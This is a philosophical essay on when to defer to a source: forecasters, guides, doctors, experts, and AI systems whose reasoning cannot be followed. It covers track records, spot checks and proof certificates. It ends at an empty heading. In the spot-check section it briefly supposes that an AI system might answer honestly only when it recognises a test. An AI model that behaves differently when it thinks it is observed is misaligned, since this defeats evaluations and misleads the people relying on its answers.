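It rains on 24 of the 60 days, so before hearing a forecast the recipient gives rain a 40% chance. When Alice says 75%, the recipient settles on 70%, which violates Reflection. But Total Trust concerns all the days when Alice is at least 75% confident, including those when she is certain. There are 24 such days, and it rains on 18 of them, which is exactly 75%, so the recipient does totally trust her about rain.

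Suppose that each day the recipient can take a bet that wins 28 if it rains and loses 72 if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking only if rain is more than 72% likely. A recipient who relies on the prior 40% always refuses and gains nothing over the 60 days. Alice would take the bet on 24 days and win 18 times, gaining 72 in total. A recipient who heard each forecast and then decided would bet only on the four days when Alice was certain, and would gain 112.

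Alice loses 40 on the days when she says 75%, because she is slightly overconfident. Her gains on the days when she is certain outweigh this loss, so the recipient should prefer her decisions to those based on the prior opinion. The recipient's updated opinion is better still, because it combines her forecast with something the recipient knows about her that she has not taken into account. Under Reflection, the recipient's updated opinion would be the same as Alice's.

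*Local Trust* draws the same lesson for a patient whose doctor gives a treatment a 70% chance of working. The patient may reasonably prefer the doctor's estimate to their own earlier guess and still improve on that estimate by considering their own medical history.

### Replacing reasons or adding to them

Other philosophers have debated a similar question, mostly in terms of belief rather than probability. In effect, they ask whether the cart tracks on the right-hand road should still count at all once the guide has said "left".

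Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate political authority's orders replace a person's own reasons for and against an action. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, applies this to belief. Under her pre-emption thesis, an authority's belief is a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". A person is justified in treating someone as an authority if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out themselves. Zagzebski allows that a GPS system can be an authority. Jennifer Lackey and others hold instead that an authority's view is further evidence, perhaps very strong, to weigh with everything else, which is often called the total evidence view.

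The main argument for pre-emption is Raz's track-record argument. Suppose an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do on some class of questions. If I form my own view first and then give the authority's view extra weight, I will sometimes still disagree with it. When I overrule it, I make mistakes at my own higher rate instead of its lower one, so I do best by always following it.

Some figures show how far this works. Suppose that the better guide is right at 90 of 100 forks, that the traveller's own judgement would be right at 70, and that their mistakes are independent:

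| | Guide right | Guide wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller right | 63 | 7 |
| Traveller wrong | 27 | 3 |

The traveller and the guide disagree at 34 forks, and the guide is right at 27 of them. Counting all the forks, a traveller who always follows the guide takes the correct road 90 times. One who overrules the guide at a random half of those 34 forks takes it only 80 times. Overruling the guide helps only if the traveller can pick out the forks where the guide is probably wrong. Tracks might reveal those forks if they are a very reliable sign and the guide hasn't seen them.

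The traveller's own judgement can still be useful at the other forks. When the traveller and the guide agree, they are right 95% of the time. When they disagree, the guide is right 79% of the time. If a night at the inn is worth 85 and reaching the town is worth 100, the traveller should go when they agree and stay when they disagree, which is worth 91.9 on average. Always following the guide would average 90. The traveller should never choose a different road from the guide's, but their own judgement still affects whether they should travel.

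In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), Arnon Keren accepts that authorities give pre-emptive reasons but denies that Raz's justification carries over from action to belief. In Raz's example, a person can only sell shares or not sell them. Someone who disagrees with an expert about what to believe can also suspend judgement, which Keren regards as second best but at least a way to avoid error. Zagzebski replies that experts can suspend judgement too, so we should believe when they believe and suspend when they do. She concedes that people who care more about avoiding falsehood than about gaining truth might reasonably suspend more often. In the traveller example, a traveller who wanted to be 85% sure before believing anything would suspend judgement at all 34 disagreements.

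In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) adds that an authority must be substantially better placed than the recipient. We would not normally treat someone who is right 80% of the time as an authority over someone who is right 78% of the time. A simple calculation supports this view. If their mistakes on yes-or-no questions are independent, the better judge is right 93% of the time when they agree but only 53% when they disagree. A recipient who treated every answer as 80% likely would lose most of the information in the two opinions combined. Zagzebski's condition, that the authority be more likely to reach the truth, seems to allow pre-emption even in this case.

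A more practical defence of pre-emption is that people tend to overrate their own judgement, so they may do better to ignore it. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, grants that an ideal thinker might instead give expert testimony a great deal of weight and their own assessment a little. If the traveller in the example wrongly believed they were right 95% of the time, they would overrule the guide at every disagreement and take the correct road only 70 times. Ignoring their own judgement would lose them only 1.9 correct choices. This is a good reason for many people to adopt a rule of deferring, but it doesn't show that their own evidence is worthless.

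### Evidence that the source has already considered

Whether the tracks should count also depends on whether the guide has seen them. In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann defend a limited form of pre-emption on this basis. They argue that when laypeople learn what an authority believes, they typically have reason to think the authority has evaluated their evidence better than they could. This undercuts their own use of that evidence. If the guide saw the tracks and still said "left", the traveller should stop treating them as a separate reason to go right, since the guide's answer already takes them into account. This reasoning doesn't apply if a cart made the tracks after the guide last passed.

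The case for setting one's own assessment aside is strongest when the recipient cannot assess the evidence. Worsnip gives the example of people without technical training who study climate data to find out for themselves whether humans are warming the planet. He thinks they are making a mistake even if they reach the right conclusion, and that people who refuse to interpret data they can't understand aren't irrationally neglecting evidence. The two views nearly coincide for people without the training, because they have the data but no usable reasons of their own to add to the experts' conclusion.

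Jäger's main objection to pre-emption concerns people who do have usable reasons. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), he calls Zagzebski's approach "Hobbesian" and proposes a "Socratic" alternative, in which authorities help people understand a subject better. Under the pre-emption thesis, a student who has good reasons for a belief and then finds that the teacher agrees would have to stop basing the belief on those reasons. The student would still have a true belief but would seem to understand less, which few teachers would want. The objection is weaker when the recipient only needs an answer to act on, as the traveller does.

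It is also unclear whether people can replace their reasons at will. Trent Dougherty doubts it, according to Zagzebski, who agrees that the psychology deserves study.

### Absurd and monstrous advice

Suppose a doctor who has always given sensible advice tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient obviously shouldn't. Lackey argues that people can recognise advice as absurd only by using their own judgement about the matter, which, under the pre-emption thesis, they should set aside.

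Defenders of pre-emption can reply that the patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority. Jäger suggests that a person is an authority only at a particular time, and so can lose that status. According to Jäger, Thomas Grundmann thinks that laypeople can judge this without assessing the medical question themselves. They may find that other authorities disagree, that the advice contains a logical mistake, or that it implies something false in another field. Zagzebski likewise allows that a Catholic may conclude after careful reflection that the Church is no more likely than they are to be right about a particular teaching. But a Catholic who did this often would come to doubt the Church's general reliability.

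The reply works for the pills, but it relies heavily on the patient's own opinion. Before the visit, the patient might have put the odds that anyone should take 4,000 pills a day at one in a million. Even if the doctor always gave this advice when it was right, and gave it by mistake to only one patient in 10,000, the odds that the advice was right would be about 1 to 100. The patient therefore rejects the advice because of a strong prior belief about pills. Pre-emption may describe what to do once a source has passed such a test, but the test itself depends partly on the patient's own reasons.

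Worsnip thinks Lackey's objection is weaker against a broad consensus than against a single expert. It is hard to imagine nearly all doctors recommending 4,000 pills a day. If they did, it wouldn't be obvious that a layperson should refuse to believe them, because some scientific truths seem absurd at first.

Lackey points out that a person who grew up among white supremacists or terrorists may conscientiously judge that the community's leaders are the best guides to the truth. The pre-emption thesis would then give this person no reason to question the leaders' monstrous teachings. One answer is to require that an authority actually be better placed to know the truth. Jäger distinguishes real authorities from people who are merely believed to be authorities, as these leaders are. This saves the definition of authority but doesn't help the follower, who cannot tell the difference.

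When advice depends on both facts and values, separating them limits the harm that deferring can do. Worsnip notes that an epidemiologist who knows how a virus spreads is not necessarily an expert on how to weigh infection against loneliness or lost schooling. Philosophers disagree about whether people should defer on moral questions at all. Under Value, a recipient defers only about what is likely, so deferring to a doctor about a treatment's effects doesn't commit the patient to the doctor's view of which risks are worth taking.

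### What the recipient has to know about the source

A recipient who can't check today's answer may still have some idea of how often the source is right. How much this helps depends on which principle of deference the recipient uses. To follow Reflection, the recipient must think each probability the source states is exactly right. Alice doesn't meet this standard because her probability is off by five points on the days when she says 75%.

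Total Trust can hold despite that gap, but whether it does can depend on very small differences. If it had rained on 13 of those 20 days instead of 14, Alice would have lost 28 in total on the bet described above, and the recipient would have done better to refuse every time. Twenty forecasts are too few to distinguish a true rate of 70% from one of 65%, so a recipient will seldom have a good enough record to know that a source should make every decision about some question.

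It is much easier to judge whether to let the source make one particular decision. If the bet on rain were at even money, a recipient who would otherwise refuse it would gain by letting Alice decide, as long as it rained on more than half of the days when she said 75% or more. It rained on three quarters of those days, so a few mistaken entries in the record would not change the conclusion.

Knowing only a source's overall reliability justifies delegating only some decisions to it. If the 90% guide claims to be certain at every fork, a traveller who follows Reflection will become certain too, despite knowing that the guide is wrong one time in ten. The traveller can still safely let the guide decide whether to set off if a night at the inn is worth 70, but not if it is worth 95, because the guide would set off in both cases.

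Under Zagzebski's version of pre-emption, the recipient only needs to judge that the source is more likely than they are to be right, which is often obvious even without a numerical estimate. On the total evidence view, the recipient also needs to know how strong their own evidence is and whether the source has already used it. People can often avoid having to work this out by telling the source what they know. A patient can mention an old allergy, and a traveller can ask the guide about the cart tracks. If the guide can explain the tracks and still says "left", the traveller no longer has to decide how much weight to give them.

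## How a recipient can judge a source without judging its answers

Suppose the better guide says "left", the weaker guide says "right", and nobody has told the traveller which guide is which. The traveller knows nothing about the roads, so he has to learn something about the guides to choose between them. Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem. A novice, in his sense, either has no opinions on the subject or doesn't trust them enough to use them in choosing between experts. Experts can judge one another more easily because they can start from questions they have already settled for themselves.

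Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror didn't see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might do the same job for intellectual experts:

- how well each expert answers the other's arguments
- whether other experts agree
- how people who assess experts rate them, including any degrees and accreditations
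- what interests or biases each expert has
- each expert's track record

### Arguments, credentials and interests

A novice listening to two experts debate usually can't tell whether their premises are true or how well those premises support the conclusions. But he may notice that one expert answers every point the other makes, while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks the novice can reasonably infer that the first expert knows more. This is part of his reply to Hardwig's claim that trust in experts is blind. The novice can have reasons to think that the expert has good reasons for the conclusion, even though he lacks those reasons himself.

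Goldman admits that speed and polish are poor signs of knowledge, because well-coached witnesses have them too. Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, doubts that performance in debate is any substantial evidence of expertise. A quack may raise objections as readily as a competent expert, and a novice would already need to be an expert to count only the good ones.

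Credentials partly reflect agreement with the examiners, who pass candidates for mastering the methods and facts that the examiners accept. They also mostly reflect what someone could do in the past. Grundmann gives the example of Peter Duesberg, who became famous as a virologist and later denied that a virus causes AIDS.

Novices can often discover an expert's financial interests more easily than anything else about them. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias would explain the gap, but companies might also prefer to pay for studies of their most promising drugs. Outsiders have much more trouble noticing a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of exaggerating results to attract funding.

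### When agreement adds something

Goldman warns against simply counting the people who agree with a source, though the traveller may feel much surer of "left" if ten people at the inn also say it. A guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so their agreement gives an outsider no new evidence. Similarly, a rumour is no more credible after a fourth person has repeated it.

He shows this with Bayes' rule. Let H be the claim that left is correct, let X be a guide who believes H, and let Y be somebody who agrees. Learning that both of them believe H multiplies the odds on H by

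[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)].

The first fraction is the effect of the guide's opinion alone, which is 9 for the better guide. The second is the additional effect of Y's agreement. If Y is an apprentice who believes everything the guide believes, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, so his agreement doesn't change the odds, even though he is exactly as reliable as the guide. An apprentice who follows the guide only 80% of the time also adds nothing if he is just as likely to follow when the guide is wrong as when the guide is right.

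Y's agreement is further evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when the guide is right than when the guide is wrong. This could be because Y has walked the road separately, or has listened to the guide's reasons and looked for faults in them. Suppose a more critical apprentice accepts 95% of the guide's correct answers and 40% of the mistaken ones. His agreement multiplies the odds that left is correct by a further 2.4 or so, which raises the probability from 90% to about 96%.

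A small group can therefore outweigh a larger one. Suppose five villagers say "right" because the same uncle told them so, and two others, who explored the valley separately, say "left". If the uncle and the two explorers are each correct 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, left is 60% likely to be correct even though the vote is five to two against it.

John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices may treat experts' opinions as independent unless they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field have very often learned from the same teachers and colleagues. But he thinks novices can often expect scientists to be partly independent, since scientists criticise one another's work. Near-unanimity among scientists is therefore good evidence, but a novice who knows little about how each side formed its views can't conclude much from a modest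 majority.

### Track records

Goldman thinks a source's track record may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that novices who can't judge an answer when it is given can still use one, because anyone can eventually check some of the statements that only experts can assess now, such as the forecast of an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130. Someone who has seen several of an astronomer's forecasts come true can conclude, without understanding astronomy, that the astronomer has some special way of knowing.

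The novice can then infer that people the astronomer trained or vouches for are probably good too. So a few records that he has seen for himself can give him reason to trust many experts whose records he hasn't seen.

This method has limits. Grundmann points out that historians and philosophers don't generally make predictions, and that many scientific predictions come true only in laboratories, where laypeople couldn't understand the results. Jurors cannot leave the court to look up an expert witness's record. Martire, Neal and colleagues count such procedural constraints among the main obstacles for laypeople evaluating experts (*Psychological insights for judging expertise and implications for adversarial legal contexts*).

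A visible success may also be evidence of the wrong skill. If a car's new brake pads work well, the mechanic is evidently good at fitting brake pads, but the car may not have needed new ones. Levy (2024) gives this example in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* and adds that asking how often friends' mechanics recommend new pads wouldn't settle the matter, because the friends may drive differently. A fair comparison would require randomly assigning a large sample of drivers to mechanics.

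### Levy's objection

Levy accepts that all five kinds of evidence are relevant and that people use them. But he denies that they can help a novice who really does not know whom to trust, because using them well takes expertise that the novice lacks.

People who dissent from climate science often admit that most climate scientists agree with one another, but attribute the agreement to groupthink. To judge that charge, a novice would have to know how much climate scientists should rely on one another. All scientists accept many results on trust, and the right amount of trust varies by field. If the novice looks at each side's interests instead, the dissenters reply that scientists want grants and prestige. Credentials don't settle the dispute either, since Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported the campaign to cast doubt on climate science.

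Levy compares a novice who judges such matters to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who judges questions outside their own field. If a virologist's opinion about the economic costs of a lockdown is unreliable, a novice's is unlikely to be better. He concludes that people use Goldman's criteria only to extend the trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities comes to trust the people they employ, and someone who trusts a dissenting institute comes to trust its fellows. Both have checked credentials, but only the first started from a reliable institution.

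Vu Duc, Hiernaux and Sartenaer took this to be radical scepticism about learning from experts. Levy replied in *Knowledge about skepticism* (2026) that novices can gain knowledge from experts and be rationally justified in believing them. He doubts only that the criteria give this knowledge the kind of foundation Goldman wanted.

Levy concedes that "trust well" may not be very useful advice. In *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism* (2025), Simpson and Handfield make a similar point against his earlier book *Bad Beliefs*, which defends deferring to the authorities in one's own community. They argue that deference helps a community only if its members have some way to tell good sources from bad. Some nineteenth-century explorers, for example, relied on other people's knowledge of navigation but dismissed indigenous people's life-saving advice about food. Levy replies in *Being Rational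 about Radical Environmentalism* (2025) that Simpson and Handfield badly mischaracterise his view.

### A reply to Levy

The most promising reply appeals to track records. A driver whose car wouldn't start this morning and now does can see, without trusting any university or newspaper, that the mechanic succeeded. Levy himself allows that a record of repairs can help people choose between mechanics. If the driver then trusts a colleague the mechanic recommends, he is extending his trust as Levy describes, but that trust began with something he saw.

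*The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust* (Douven and Kriegeskorte, 2026) simulates a community that starts without trusted experts. Its 376 simulated agents used the probabilities that 376 real people had given to 1,200 general-knowledge claims. At first, each agent was equally likely to consult any member of the community. If that member's probability was closer to the truth than its own, the agent became more likely to consult that member again. Over many rounds, the agents increasingly consulted the most accurate members, especially when they pooled their experience. However, the simulation revealed the truth after every consultation, so it supports the reply only where recipients eventually find out whether the advice was correct. Douven and Kriegeskorte also present their model as a description of how trust can arise, and leave open when that trust is justified.

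A sign of expertise is also stronger evidence when it is harder to fake. If 80% of experts and 80% of well-coached frauds sound fluent, fluency is not evidence of expertise. But suppose the recipient can see how some yes-or-no predictions turn out, and an expert gets 90% of them right while a fraud gets half. The expert is then about 19 times as likely as the fraud to get five in a row right.

Levy's cases are long public disputes in which both sides have had the time and money to acquire impressive credentials and skilled debaters. He notes that disputes with clear records tend not to last. The disputes that do last are therefore the ones in which the criteria are least useful, so they are a poor sample for judging how well the criteria work elsewhere.

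This reply doesn't help a novice who must take a side in one of those surviving disputes. Grundmann would tell the novice to presume that scientists are at least minimally expert, because a well-run science selects people for talent and training and rewards them for criticising one another. The novice should then follow their consensus unless there is evidence that the science is badly run, as Soviet genetics was when Lysenko's ideas dominated it. This advice is sensible for people who already trust science, but dissenters typically say that the science in question is badly run, which raises Levy's problem again.

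### What a spot check proves

A recipient who can't check every answer may still be able to check a few. Suppose an accountant has given a firm 5,000 answers about tax. The firm picks 100 of them at random and pays a second accountant to check them, and all 100 are right. If the first accountant's error rate is e, the chance of such a clean result is about

(1 − e)¹⁰⁰.

This is 5% when e is 2.95%, and lower for any higher error rate. The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%.

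The 95% describes how the method performs. If the true error rate were 3% or more, fewer than one check in 20 would find no errors. The probability that this accountant's error rate is below 3% also depends on what the firm had reason to believe before the check. A firm that initially considered every error rate equally likely should now be about 95% sure that the rate is below 3%, but a firm that already had good reason to suspect the accountant should be less sure.

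For more than about 30 checks without an error, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of checks:

| Random checks, all clean | Highest error rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One error among 100 checks raises the limit to 4.7%, and two raise it to 6.2%. Even if the checks find no errors, nearly 150 of the 5,000 answers could be wrong, and some of those could be very harmful.

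The calculation also assumes that the second accountant notices every mistake. If she notices only half of them, the limit doubles to about 6%. If both accountants learned the same mistaken rule, the second will approve every answer based on it, however many she checks.

Above all, the result applies only to the answers from which the firm drew its sample. Suppose the second accountant can check only 4,000 of the 5,000 answers, because the other 1,000 are opinions about how a court would treat schemes that no court has considered. If the firm draws its 100 answers from the 4,000, a clean result puts an upper bound of 3% on the error rate for those 4,000. The error rate for all 5,000 could still be as high as 22%, because all 1,000 opinions might be wrong.

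### From checked answers to unchecked ones

The firm can draw conclusions about those 1,000 opinions only if it assumes that the accountant is about as reliable on them as on the rest. This may be false, since the unchecked questions may be harder. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* raises this problem for AI systems that screen out misinformation. Developers could test such a system on scientific claims that experts are very unlikely to give up, such as that the Sun is a star. But experts probably reached lasting agreement on the questions that were easiest to answer, so a system could judge all of these claims correctly and still be unreliable on the disputed claims that people want it to judge.

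A source may also be worse at uncheckable questions because it has had no chance to learn from its mistakes on them. Bach's *In Defence of Armchair Expertise* notes that stockbrokers, clinical psychiatrists and long-term political forecasters generally do no better than novices. He reports that empirical researchers agree experts become reliable only if they get feedback during training, and these fields don't provide enough of it. Similarly, an accountant who never hears what the courts decided can't get better at predicting their decisions.

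The firm can sort the checkable answers by difficulty to see whether accuracy falls as the questions get harder. If the accountant was right about 99% of the easy questions, 95% of the moderate ones and 80% of the hard ones, the firm has little reason to expect even 80% on still harder questions.

Selection can also make a source's track record misleading. A swindler could write to 1,024 people about a share price, telling half that it will rise next week and half that it will fall. The following week he writes only to the people who got the correct forecast, and splits them in the same way. After ten weeks, one person has received ten correct forecasts in a row and has good reason to be impressed, unless she finds out about the other 1,023. The same thing happens without any fraud when 1,024 forecasters guess and a newspaper interviews the most successful one.

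Sources can also influence which of their answers others can check. A forecaster might give exact dates when he is confident and say that prices will fall "eventually" when he isn't. His dated forecasts would have an excellent record, but that record would be a poor guide to his vague ones. The firm avoided part of this problem by drawing its own sample instead of asking the accountant for examples.

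Finally, a source may behave differently when it knows that nobody can check. A mechanic might recommend unnecessary repairs only to customers who don't understand cars. A hundred customers who do understand cars could then all report honest recommendations, and the next customer, who doesn't, could still pay for a part she didn't need. Similarly, an AI system that could tell test questions from real ones might answer honestly only when tested.

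Unannounced checks can deter this kind of dishonesty even if they are rare, though they don't make an honest source any better at hard questions. If the mechanic gains 200 from an unnecessary repair that nobody discovers, and loses 5,000 in future business from one that somebody does, cheating becomes unprofitable once customers check about 4% of repairs. This works only if the mechanic can't tell which repairs customers will check, and if checking is possible. Customers can check some repairs they otherwise couldn't by taking the old part home and occasionally having another mechanic examine it.

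### Certificates

A source can sometimes make its own reliability almost irrelevant by supplying a certificate, which is extra information that lets the recipient check a particular answer quickly. For example, someone who says that 8,633 is not a prime number can add that it equals 89 × 97. Finding those factors by hand takes a while, but anyone can multiply them in a minute, and the result is the same no matter who supplied them.

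A certificate for one claim may not be enough for a slightly different one. If a guide marks a route on an accurate map, the traveller can add up the distances and confirm that the route is 12 kilometres long. He would have to do much more work to confirm that no other route is shorter.

Proofs in a formal language such as Lean are certificates for mathematical theorems. The nine conjectures that an OpenAI model settled in the 2026 study by Khaitan and colleagues have Lean proofs. A small program at the core of Lean, called the kernel, checks the proofs.

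The model failed to settle most of the problems it attempted, so its answers would have deserved little trust without a check. Suppose a similar model answers 100 problems and gets ten right. If a checking procedure accepts those ten and rejects the other 90, every accepted answer is right. If the procedure also accepted 1% of the wrong answers, about 92% of the accepted answers would be right. The recipient's confidence now depends mainly on how good the procedure is. It no longer matters whether the problem was harder than earlier ones, whether the model's developers published only its successes, or whether the model behaves differently when unobserved.

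The recipient still has to trust other things, including Lean's kernel. A fault in the kernel could let a false proof through, so Lean's developers keep it small. Other programmers have written separate checkers that can check the same proof. A second checker is most useful if its author didn't copy the first one's code, because copied code could contain the same fault.

The proof may also rest on assumptions that the recipient wouldn't accept. Lean lets authors add their own axioms. It also lets them write "sorry" in place of missing steps, though this produces a warning. Anyone can use Lean to list the axioms behind a theorem, and the list shows whether the proof relies on "sorry".

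The formal statement is usually the hardest thing for an outsider to judge. Lean's main mathematical library, for example, defines any number divided by zero as zero, because it is convenient for division always to have a result. One can therefore prove in Lean that there is a number x for which 1/x = 0, although there is no such number in ordinary arithmetic. The proof is correct, but a reader who didn't know the definition would misunderstand the result. The missing conditions in two of the questions the OpenAI model answered caused a similar problem.

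A formal statement is generally much shorter than its proof, so checking that it expresses the original conjecture takes less work, but the checker needs to know both the subject and the formal language. A recipient who knows neither is again a novice, now facing a smaller question, and Goldman's criteria can help answer it. If several mathematicians who had no part in the work read the statement separately and agree that it expresses the conjecture, their agreement is good evidence that it does.

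Most advice comes with no certificate of this kind. A doctor can't formally prove that a patient has a particular disease, because a proof could only show what follows from a description of the patient, and someone would still have to check whether the description was true.

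## Relying on AI answers whose reasoning the recipient cannot follow

A doctor can't prove a diagnosis but can usually explain it to another doctor. When an AI system marks a shadow on a scan as cancer, the patient may be relying on an answer that nobody can explain, including the people who built the system.

### Testimony or instrument reading

An AI system has something in common with both a witness and a thermometer. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024) compares asking a friend who the 39th US president was with asking ChatGPT. Both answer "Jimmy Carter", and the recipient seems to believe it in much the same way. But ChatGPT is also a machine, and people don't regard a thermometer's reading as testimony.

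Whether an AI's answer is testimony or an instrument reading affects what a recipient needs to be justified in believing it. Non-reductionists think hearers have a default right to believe testimony, but users of instruments have no such right. According to Ernest Sosa, a reading justifies a belief only if the instrument is reliable in the situation and the user has some basis for assuming so, such as its past success or other people's word. Someone who knows nothing about a new chatbot might therefore have a right to believe its answer if the answer is testimony, but not if it is a reading.

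Most accounts of testimony exclude machines because they require a testifier to have beliefs or intentions, or to take responsibility for what they say. Billy Wheeler proposes instead that a testifier must be able to deceive or withhold information as the situation demands, and thinks some machines can. Even if he is right, recipients may not have a default right to believe these machines. Reid defended that right by appealing to people's natural tendency to tell the truth, and a machine's ability to deceive is no evidence that it has this tendency.

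The comparison with instruments has problems too. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller object that no instrument is perfectly accurate, so Sosa's condition would leave nobody justified in believing a clock. Iizuka replies that people normally interpret a clock's reading instead of taking it at face value, so someone who sees 1:55:06 concludes only that it is about 1:55. Freiman also points out that theories of instruments were designed for clocks and thermometers, whose output isn't in sentences. Unlike a thermometer, which measures one quantity, a chatbot can produce sentences about anything.

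Iizuka classifies beliefs by how the recipient treats the AI system's output. People who accept an answer at face value treat the system as a testifier, while those who interpret the answer treat the system as an instrument. People can treat human speakers either way too. For example, a parent who plans for twenty minutes when a teenager says "five minutes" is treating the teenager as an instrument.

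On this approach, the reliability of the recipient's beliefs depends heavily on how well they interpret the output. Recipients who are good at spotting bad answers can form beliefs that are more reliable than the source, like the traveller who could spot some of the weaker guide's mistakes. But Iizuka warns that AI systems may not give the same signs of error as people, so skill at spotting people's mistakes may not carry over to AI.

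A recipient who cannot follow an AI system's reasoning seems to need some evidence that the system is reliable. In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) reaches a similar position, arguing that a language model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances but is not a credible ordinary testifier under any of the main theories of testimony. DuVall concludes that a belief based merely on the model's word is unjustified.

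### Whether generative AI merits trust

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, distinguishes interpersonal trust, such as trusting a tax adviser to be thorough, from object trust, such as trusting a parachute to open, and argues that generative AI deserves neither.

Pritchard thinks informants merit interpersonal trust only if they believe what they tell people. Stella, the creationist who teaches evolution, doesn't believe what she teaches, and he expects that her pupils would feel betrayed if they found out. In his view, generative AI isn't a candidate for this kind of trust because it imitates human reasoning without understanding its own output, and so has no beliefs.

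Pritchard acknowledges that some researchers disagree about understanding. The model that settled nine open conjectures in geometric analysis can't simply have copied existing answers, though this doesn't prove that it has beliefs. The issue matters less to a recipient who only wants a correct answer. Pritchard says that Stella's pupils can and should rely on what she teaches them.

Pritchard's case against object trust is a bigger problem for such a recipient. He grants that generative AI is reliable, in that its answers are very likely to be accurate. But he argues that a trustworthy object must also be safe, meaning that it could not easily have failed. For example, a parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails on every jump is reliable but not safe.

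Pritchard thinks knowledge requires safety too. If you conclude from the long odds that your lottery ticket has lost, you are almost certainly right. But you don't know it, because a few balls could easily have fallen differently. You would know if you had read the result in a respected newspaper.

Pritchard argues that generative AI is unsafe because it sometimes invents facts and sources, and because changes to an image that are too small for people to see can make a system describe it completely wrongly. He attributes such errors to what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference", meaning that the system produces the sort of answer an expert might give, whether or not it is true.

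High accuracy scores can't refute this argument, since Pritchard already accepts that generative AI is reliable. He may even overestimate its reliability. In the audit of six labs' models described earlier, GPT-5.6-sol was right only about 82% of the time, and the model that attempted the open conjectures settled about one in ten. But none of these figures measures safety. A better test of safety would be to ask a system the same question in many slightly different ways and see how often a correct answer turned into a wrong one.

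Whether generative AI is a safe source probably depends on the question. A model might correctly name the capital of Austria however the question was phrased, and still invent court cases. Pritchard seems to judge newspapers by the type of question too. He says they are safe for lottery results because they take great care to print those correctly.

Developers can also build in checks. Marchal and colleagues describe research agents that compare several sources and go back over their steps when the sources conflict. If these checks catch enough fabrications, the final answer could be safe even if the underlying model is as indifferent to truth as Pritchard believes.

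It is also doubtful that a recipient deciding what to do needs safety in addition to a high probability of success. A 1% chance of death is too high for most parachutists, however the failure would come about. If a reserve parachute also fails 1% of the time, independently of the main one, it cuts the chance of disaster to one in 10,000. That reduction is reason enough to carry a reserve, though Pritchard thinks parachutists carry one for the sake of safety. The lottery example is harder to explain in terms of probability and is good evidence that knowledge requires safety.

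Pritchard thinks people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they also have independent support for the answer, for example from checking it. Recipients who can't check the answer have to look for that support in evidence about the system.

### Computational reliabilism

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) develops a theory of when such evidence is enough. The paper is about computer simulations and starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know all the elements of the process that bear on whether its result is justified.

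Durán and Formanek distinguish two ways a person can be unable to follow a computer's process. The person may lack access to some of the steps, perhaps because the computer discards them too quickly, or may have access to every step but be unable to check them all. Someone who knows a computer's hardware thoroughly could follow a program that prints "hello world", so that program isn't opaque to them. A process is essentially opaque if no one could ever follow it, given human limits on time and mental capacity. Most processes in computational science are like this. If people had to check every step before believing a result, they could believe hardly any of the field's results.

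Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion by dropping the requirement. Their view, computational reliabilism, is a form of process reliabilism on which people can be justified in believing an opaque system's results because the system is reliable. They identify four sources of evidence for its reliability:

- verification and validation, which test whether the program computes what its designers intended and whether its results match measurements
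- robustness analysis, which examines whether results survive changes to the model's assumptions
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- the knowledge of the experts who build and use the simulation

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. He defines a reliable algorithm as one with a tendency to produce true outputs most of the time in appropriate cases, which a good record alone doesn't guarantee. He compares it to a microscope. Biologists trust microscopes because their makers use the laws of optics, trained observers know what to look for, and other scientists can dispute what somebody claims to have seen. Similarly, the evidence about an algorithm's reliability includes its technical performance, how well it fits established science, and whether it has survived other people's scrutiny.

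Durán uses a notorious 2016 system to illustrate why technical performance is not enough. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.95 on a common measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect. When they shuffled the labels and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photos.

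Durán denies that this justified believing that a person was a criminal, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions that the network did not take into account. He adds that researchers can produce high accuracy by choosing the data and settings carefully, and that Ptolemy's astronomy made accurate predictions even though it wrongly had the planets going round the Earth.

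The published score doesn't establish that the network would be right about new faces 95% of the time. A critic could reply that if it were, a reliabilist should accept its verdicts, however odd its method. About 730 of the roughly 1,850 photos, or 39%, showed people who were wanted or convicted, and the rest showed people without convictions. If a classifier sorts 95% of each group correctly, about 93% of the people it labels criminal in this collection will be criminals. In a town of 10,000 where 100 people are wanted or convicted, the same classifier will label 95 of them criminal, along with 495 other people, so only 16% of those it labels criminal will be wanted or convicted.

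### Objections to computational reliabilism

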